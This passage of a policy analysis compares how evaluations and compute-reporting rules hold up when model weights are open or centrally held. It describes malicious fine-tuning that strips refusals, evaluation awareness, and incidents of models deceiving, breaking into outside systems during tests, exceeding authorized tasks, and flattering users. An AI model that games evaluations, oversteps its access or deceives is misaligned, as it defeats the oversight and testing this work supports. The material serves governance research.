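Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to informal channels and to providers beyond the reach of Western regulation, where nobody can monitor their use. It also makes countries without large data centres more dependent on foreign clouds. A second policy would restrict open models but offer subsidised access to monitored cloud services. This would keep more of the activity where auditors can see it, though people determined to evade oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers a third policy, which leaves weights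 open and builds checks into the chips that run them.

The evidence for displacement is suggestive. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both findings show that people evade restrictions on chip exports and workplace AI use, but neither measures how many people would go underground if open-weight releases stopped, or whether total harm would rise. Controls on closed models can also cause displacement, as Palantir's advice to its customers after the June export order suggests.

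A small effect of this kind can reverse a ranking. At even odds, A was worth 6.5 and C was worth 6. Suppose that A is a strict control on providers and that adopting it drives some developers and users towards open weights. If it lowers the chance of the centralized world from 50% to below 44%, A is worth less than C. At 30%, A is worth 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.7, which is also less than B. An intervention can also raise the chance of the world it is designed for. CFG argues that research into hardening open models would reduce the political pressure to ban them, which would make an open-weight future more likely.

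An intervention's effect on which world arrives needs a separate assessment, because value retained measures only how much harm the intervention prevents once a world has arrived. An intervention that prevented no harm in either world could still matter a great deal by making one of them more likely. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how people weigh misuse against the concentration of power, and a robustness test can't settle that disagreement about values.

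Harm can also change how likely each future is. At the end of CFG's story about the broken safeguards, the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of weights from any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In its Big AI story, a series of deepfake crises pushes the US government towards restricting open models.

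## Evaluations of capability and safety

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, meant to inform a decision, usually whether to release the model and with what protections. Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models' potential systemic risks, according to *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. The requirement also covers openly licensed models, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

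### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Capability evaluations, such as AISI's 70 hacking tasks, measure what a model can do at its best. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, such as whether it deceives its user or strays beyond the task. Safeguard evaluations test whether protections against misuse hold when someone attacks them. These protections include the refusals a developer trains into the model and the filters a provider runs around it.

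A single score can reflect both a model's ability and its safeguards without separating them. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI set hacking and biology tasks for GLM-5.2 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusals are a good result for Opus 4.7's safeguards, but they leave the model's ability unmeasured, and an attacker who got past them could use whatever ability it has.

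### What has to be true for a test to reduce harm

The case for evaluations rests on four premises. Evaluators must test the model that people go on to use. They must have enough access to find a problem and enough independence to report it. Their results must reach the people who decide what to do about the model, and those people must still be able to act.

### When the weights are public

Tampering means that people may not be using the model that evaluators tested, and developers have had little success in preventing it. Researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned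 specifically to disable safeguards. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for unskilled users. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

The safety gap is the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured it in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by several methods and tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of biological and chemical hazards. The gap widened with size because larger models have more dangerous abilities for the safeguards to suppress, so a test of the released version becomes more misleading as models improve.

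MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments should test open-weight models, although some people think this is unnecessary because criminals will run versions with the safeguards removed. He points out that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it through the provider's service or by distilling it, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a provider can inspect a fine-tuning job on its own machines and refuse it. His better argument concerns Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, whose closed predecessor had reached another company's systems during a test and altered them. People who download a model for ordinary work have no reason to remove its safeguards, so they would run it with any such tendency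 unchanged. Propensity tests of open-weight models are therefore still informative about accidents, though not about deliberate misuse.

Releasing a model's weights also removes the developer's power to act on later findings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later, which was downloaded more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

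MacCarthy would have the state ban models that fail their tests. He would enforce the ban at download sites such as Hugging Face and at cloud companies that rent out servers, which would keep most businesses from using a banned model. He acknowledges that the ban would not reach companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and for them he relies on cooperation with China.

### Testing the worst case

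Evaluators can account for much of the effect of tampering by tampering with the model themselves before they measure it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, before it published the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They observe that earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how a model will behave after attackers retrain it.

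They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a seven-figure sum in dollars to spend on computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Playing that attacker, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. The work had three parts:

1. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It ended up refusing almost none of them, without getting worse at a general test of graduate-level science.
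2. To raise its ability in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
3. To raise its ability in hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or file to retrieve a hidden string. They blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

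| Test | Task | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Above the expert baseline of about 20%, but below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54%, and below o3 |
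| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in 52 protocols that are not online | Below o3, but above the other open-weight models |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Hacking puzzles kept out of training | Slightly higher than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Whole attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, for any model tested |

The Gryphon test is the best example of why the method matters. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. With its refusals removed and some extra training, the same model outscored the experts. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

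The hacking results were different. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so it had no concealed ability to uncover, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts would have improved an attacker's results only slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

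Under OpenAI's internal policy, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and the retrained gpt-oss was on the whole no better than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. A test of what attackers could make of the model, run while OpenAI could still withhold it, thus informed the company's decision to publish the weights.

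#### How far to trust a worst-case test

Tests described as "worst case" can't establish the worst a model could do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests using prompts alone give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because a prompt that nobody tried might have worked. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving tighter upper bounds. Strictly, a tampering test also gives a lower bound, though a much higher one, because somebody else may train the model better. Wallace and colleagues list several possible improvements on their own tests, which used small training sets and basic tools and didn't put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attack methods will also keep improving for as long as copies of the weights exist.

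Tse and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for this. Developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and no provider controls how they use it. They also recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training data, its tools or the way they release it.

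OpenAI invited outsiders to check the method, and one of them, the evaluation non-profit METR (2025), published an account of the review. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within fourteen working days and that suggested better ways to draw out dangerous abilities or more tests of them. METR made seventeen. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not reveal them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it did remove a comparison with an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. The review improved the measurements, but outsiders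 still could not check how close the model had come to the High level.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI also assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which is the risk its release would add to what existing models and tools already make possible. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases because so little can be done once weights are public. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

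OpenAI had retrained only its own model, gpt-oss. Other open-weight models would also have improved with similar retraining, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The conclusion about marginal risk is therefore fairly safe, but nobody had measured the worst case for the models already in circulation.

A standard based only on marginal risk has a worse flaw, which is that small permitted increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that experts score 60 on a test of some dangerous ability, that the best open-weight model scores 40, and that developers may release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so after seven releases the score can reach 40 + 7 × 3 = 61, above the experts' score, without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and say that developers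 must also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues want periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

The baseline is also debatable. Nearly every open-weight release adds no new capability compared with the best closed model, but an attacker would much rather have the same capability without filters or a provider that can close accounts. To account for this, OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which approximated what a clever attacker could get out of the closed model. This baseline generously assumes that the attacker can get around o3's refusals, so it makes the open model's marginal risk look smaller. In a 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify.

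### How many developers adapt their tests

Few developers follow OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a systematic review published by the RAND Corporation in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice, designed largely for closed models, misses risks that arise only when weights are public. They set out four approaches suited to open-weight models, labelled PE1 to PE4. They then used these as criteria to assess how models released between January 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. Of 37 model families, one met all four criteria and most met none.

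The review graded developers against its writers' own proposal, and one of those writers, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the case for tampering tests. A model family could fall short of all four criteria and still have undergone considerable conventional testing. Counting families also gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one. Even so, a score of one in 37 leaves little doubt about the general state of practice. At least one developer has adapted its evaluations to the open-weight world, but most of the models people download have not been tested this way.

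Cost is one likely reason. OpenAI used its own training systems and the equivalent of a seven-figure budget to play the attacker, and many open-weight developers have neither. Companies also have an incentive not to test, because an alarming result would force them to choose between releasing on schedule and doing what they think is right. Tse and colleagues propose scaling the tests to the stakes, with the most intensive tests and outside audits reserved for releases that exceed the best closed models, and only simplified tests for those well below them.

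### Anyone can test released weights

Evaluators have more access to open-weight models than to closed ones and can test them more independently. SaferAI could finish its tests on GLM-5.2 because nobody could deny it permission and the model did not refuse the tasks. Some tests also require the weights. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed published papers and found that researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them, while most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights.

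Downloaded weights also stay the same. A provider may alter a closed model without telling anyone, and then nobody can repeat an earlier test. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) gives this as a reason for using only open-weight models in its experiments. An attacker may tamper with the weights and use a different model from the one tested, but everyone can still tell exactly which model the evaluators tested.

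Outside testers gain these advantages only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. They can still warn the people who defend likely targets, give hosting companies a reason to drop the model, and influence the developer's next release. Before release, they need an invitation from an open-weight developer, just as they would from a closed one.

### When a provider holds the model

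In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception than before and had difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

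All four premises held in this case. OpenAI tested the model it meant to sell, its staff had full access, the results reached people who could stop the release, and nobody outside had a copy. OpenAI stopped the release because of a propensity test, the kind of test that is easiest to dismiss as academic. An open-weight developer could have made the same decision before uploading its model. Only a centralized provider, though, could have released the model, discovered the problem a month later and withdrawn it, as happened with GPT-4o.

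But the decision was entirely OpenAI's. The company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results while competing for customers. Outsiders can see that one model failed, but not how narrowly the models before it had passed. This case shows that a company can shelve a release because of an evaluation, but not that it will do so when more money is at stake or when a rival is about to release something better.

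Central control also doesn't guarantee that people use the version the evaluators tested. A provider can change a model overnight, whether to repair it or for some other reason, and outside evaluators may not hear of it. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's service can also weaken its safeguards. But unlike in the open-weight world, the provider knows which version is running and can test it again, so regulators could require retesting for every significant change.

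Outsiders depend on the provider even to learn that a test has gone wrong. MacCarthy reports that Meta disclosed the break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after opening the model to the public.

### The American testing framework

A government can reduce this dependence by testing models itself. The United States moved towards this in 2026, but the programme's design leaves the public no better informed than before.

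An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing advanced models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before its public release. The order states that this is not a mandatory licence or approval. The White House finalized the framework, which mainly concerns models' hacking ability, at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The administration did not intend to publish the framework.

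Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop*. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Various officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge. The order also makes the process for measuring hacking ability classified.

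MacCarthy calls the scheme voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls like its June order against Anthropic. Anthropic's models returned to the market after the company had worked with officials on security. Closed providers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate. As long as the model is closed, the framework gives the government access, a decision-maker and leverage over the provider, but the rest of the world gets no results it could check or use.

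The framework excludes open-weight models, even though testing before release is more urgent for them than for closed ones. If a government misses a danger in a closed model, it can still order the provider to withdraw the model later. Every copy of an open-weight model can be recalled only before the weights are uploaded, and the framework does not use that time for testing. American officials can still test such models outside the framework, as they did with Kimi K3 in July. MacCarthy adds that Washington gives up diplomatic leverage by letting Chinese open-weight models into the American market without asking for anything in return.

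The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to the latest public account of its status, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Changes since then have affected the staff who do the testing at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In November an Associated Press investigation, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), found that CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The ABC News version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),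 reported that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Political control makes testing less independent. An administration that wants a model released, or wants to punish its maker, can now influence both the testers and how their findings are used, and there is no published method anyone could use to check the result. Political control doesn't necessarily weaken the link between a test and a decision, however, since the White House can act faster than a technical office.

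### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave well only when it expects to be graded, or might hide what it can do.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of evaluation awareness in fifteen models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether that activity differed between tests and ordinary use. The signal grew with model size following a power law, which means that each doubling in size multiplies the signal by the same factor.

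A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the study does not establish that these models behaved differently when tested. The largest of them was also a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3, so the results may not hold for models that large. However, Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

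Propensity tests are the most affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because they are meant to measure how it behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences. Capability tests have a partial remedy in worst-case testing, where an evaluator trains the model to succeed at a task, which gives it less opportunity to hide that it can. Safeguard tests fall in between, because a model might refuse dangerous requests more firmly when it detects an evaluator, but a filter outside the model works the same way whoever sends the request.

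A central provider can catch the problem by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in millions of recorded real conversations. Nobody has such records for an open-weight model, but anyone can look for the problem in its internals, as Chaudhary and colleagues did. Comparing behaviour probably works better for rare faults, but examining internals is harder for a company to suppress. Outsiders studying a closed model can do neither without the provider's permission.

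### Use before the tests end

Testing a model "before deployment" usually means testing it before customers get it. But the developer's own staff can start using it much earlier to write software and do research, sometimes with access to sensitive systems. The model may do damage during this internal use, which a release test comes too late to prevent. A model can also first cause harm in the test itself, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

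The American framework addresses part of this. Axios reports that during the 30-day review, the company would limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment, and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public release rather than early versions. This makes the government more likely to test the version that customers will get, but the model may already have been in use inside the company for months when the review starts. A single test can't both protect the developer's own systems, which requires testing before staff get wide access, and check the finished product, which requires testing later.

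Publishing or withholding weights doesn't affect this period, because the model is still in the developer's hands in both worlds. A test before internal use is therefore one of the few evaluations whose value hardly depends on which world arrives. Its weakness in both worlds is that, unless the law requires the test, only the people who would have to slow down for it know that it is due.

### Which evaluations keep their value

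| Evaluation | Open-weight world | Centralized world |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the model as released | Understates what attackers can obtain | Useful while the provider keeps the tested version and its controls in place |
| Ability after tampering | Highly useful before the upload, afterwards only as a warning | Useful for judging the danger of theft and of fine-tuning services |
| Tendencies | Useful for people who run the model unmodified | Useful throughout, since the provider can withdraw or correct the model |
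| Safeguards | Little use unless the testers may change the weights | Highly useful, because the provider can repair what testers break |

The usual safeguard tests, in which testers only send prompts, almost certainly keep less than half of their value in the open-weight world. Letting testers change the weights makes the results accurate, but mostly by showing that the safeguards fail. Propensity tests lose some value too, but less, because accidents matter in both worlds. How much value capability tests lose depends on the developer. A developer that tests the worst case before releasing the weights, and is prepared to cancel the release, can prevent much of the harm that a closed provider could prevent. RAND's evidence suggests that hardly any open-weight developers currently run such tests.

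In a mixed world, capability tests on closed models can also give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, as NTIA suggested in 2024. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, and a hospital or a software company could use that time to patch its systems if it hears about the test result. If the test is classified, only the government and those it chooses to tell get the warning.

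## Reporting of computing power

Rules on reporting computing power, or compute, require companies to tell a government how much of it they use, sell or own. Their main attraction is that they can alert the government to a model before it exists, while evaluators have to wait until it does. A developer has to book chips for a training run, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before it starts. A government told at that point has months to arrange tests, ask about security or object to a planned release of the weights.

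### Three duties under one name

"Compute reporting" can mean any of three duties, which fall on different companies.

| Duty | Who reports | What the government learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | The developer | That a large model is coming, and whose it is | Anything about runs the developer keeps quiet |
| Reporting of cloud customers | Companies that rent out chips | Who is renting enough chips for a large run | What happens on chips that a developer owns |
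| Tracking of chips | Chip makers, exporters and data centres | Where the chips are | What anyone is computing on them |

Cloud companies' checks on their customers are called "know your customer", a term from banking. Chip tracking can mean keeping sales records or checking where an installed chip is. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge came from at most 1,000 kilometres away.

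The reporting duties are most useful together. If a developer hides a training run on rented chips, the cloud company's report can expose it. If the developer owns its chips, only the chip records show that it could have trained a large model.

### How to count a training run

The unit is a single arithmetic operation, usually a multiplication or an addition of two numbers. Engineers write FLOP, for floating-point operation. For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

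training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, this includes only the parameters used for that token. Some developers of open-weight models have published the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens in their technical reports, so anyone can estimate the total training computation.

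| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their theoretical top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the Nvidia H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $70 million. The chips work half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the same run would take twice as long and cost about $140 million.

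Two developers can therefore honestly report the same total for very different runs, depending on the precision of their arithmetic. They also have to decide what to count. The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Compute is also used in later reinforcement learning, where the model generates huge numbers of attempts, and in producing artificial text to train on. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Commission's guidelines also count the generation of artificial training data.

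### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines for breaking them.

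American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Illinois has enacted a third law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under these laws, a developer whose training compute exceeds the threshold must publish how it manages risks and what it found in its models, but California doesn't require it to register each training run with the state.

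*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as intended to produce evidence for later policy. It treats which companies to cover as one of the design choices California still faces in implementing the law.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. Commerce also proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the proposal was not in force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal replacement may use the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft circulating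 in Congress in October that treats models above that threshold as frontier models.

### What the thresholds assume

A compute threshold reduces harm only if danger rises with training compute, large training runs are few and visible, and a report leads the government to someone it can compel to act.

Solid evidence supports the assumption about danger, within limits. Developers that keep the same recipe and increase the compute get better models fairly regularly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. A regulator who knows the compute behind a new model can therefore make a reasonable guess at how it compares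 with others of the same date. Compute is a less reliable guide when comparing models of different dates, because recipes improve.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

To measure that improvement, Ho and colleagues used the equation

ability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

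If an ability costs 10²⁶ operations today, its cost after t years is

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

If the computation needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations falls sixfold each year, it is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year. It falls to 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10, which gives t = log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A model that just crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶ could therefore be matched about 15 months later by one that crosses neither that threshold nor the European one of 10²⁵. At $2 per chip-hour, the price of the run would have fallen from $70–140 million to $7–14 million.

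The factor of six is uncertain, mostly because k is. Each Llama generation gives a different answer:

| Basis for k | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 months |
| Llama | 5-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 17 months |
| Average | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |

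Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to drop it. Their equation also assumes that recipes improve equally at every size of run, and they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of how the assumption could fail: a mixture of experts might save only about a tenth of the compute in a small run, but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work like that, the compute needed for a given ability falls more slowly as it gets smaller. The first drop, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, is therefore safer to predict than the next one.

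### Kaplan's disclosure

In the centralized world, compute reporting ought to work well. A handful of well-known companies train the leading models, and their offices, customers and bank accounts are within reach of a court. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a regulator could check those two developers' reports against the partners' records of what they supplied.

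In that world, the weak point of reporting is the compute figure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

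On a plain reading of California's law, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model, so its developer doesn't have to publish the report required for each new frontier model. That requirement was written for the most capable models, but it doesn't cover some of the most capable in the world. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its largest models, and would then have to give the state a general account of its safety practices. A competitor that never trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold wouldn't have to report anything.

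Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. The same post calls the news bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One of them, Plan A, would let everyone share better algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If leading models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

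Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied that it depends on which abilities are dangerous. Kaplan wrote "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and this year's better methods cut the computation needed to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶. These figures are Nesov's guesses, but they show how the most dangerous abilities could require more computing power than the American threshold for a while after most good models require less.

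The disclosure also weakens the assumption that large training runs are visible. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the figure after reading Kaplan. Outsiders can see data centres, prices and release dates, but can't use them to reliably estimate the compute behind one model. This gives regulators a reason to require reports, but it also shows that a fixed threshold is a poor way to decide who must file them.

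### When the weights are public

In the open-weight world, a report on the original run still has some value, because a government can learn from it that a model is coming while the developer can still test it or hold it back. But the government must be able to enforce the requirement on the developer, and most capable open-weight models come from China. European law covers Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, but the Commission has little leverage over a company with no European business to lose. American states are in an even weaker position.

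Many important open-weight models would also have gone unreported even under a perfectly enforced rule. DeepSeek-V3 was the base for DeepSeek-R1, which brought Chinese open-weight models wide press coverage in January 2025. By the formula above, the computing power used to pretrain V3 was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Kimi K2, with a trillion total parameters, used slightly less.

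Developers have sometimes been able to avoid a rule by publishing a model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Governments learn almost nothing from compute reporting about what people do with a model after its release. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens, which is enough to change its behaviour, takes 6 × 405 billion × 100 million, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 400,000 times below the American threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so someone who removed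 its safeguards with that much fine-tuning would be about 50,000 times below the limit.

A much better-funded attacker would also go unnoticed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed a seven-figure dollar budget. At $2 per chip-hour, even $9.9 million buys only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below both thresholds. Training thresholds don't apply at all to people who only download and run a model.

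Against misuse of released models, developer reporting almost certainly retains less than half the value it could have in the centralized world. It is more useful for learning in time about the next model, provided the reporting threshold is low enough to include that model.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, saves a developer much of the cost of training. The student can learn good solutions from the teacher's answers instead of discovering them by trial and error.

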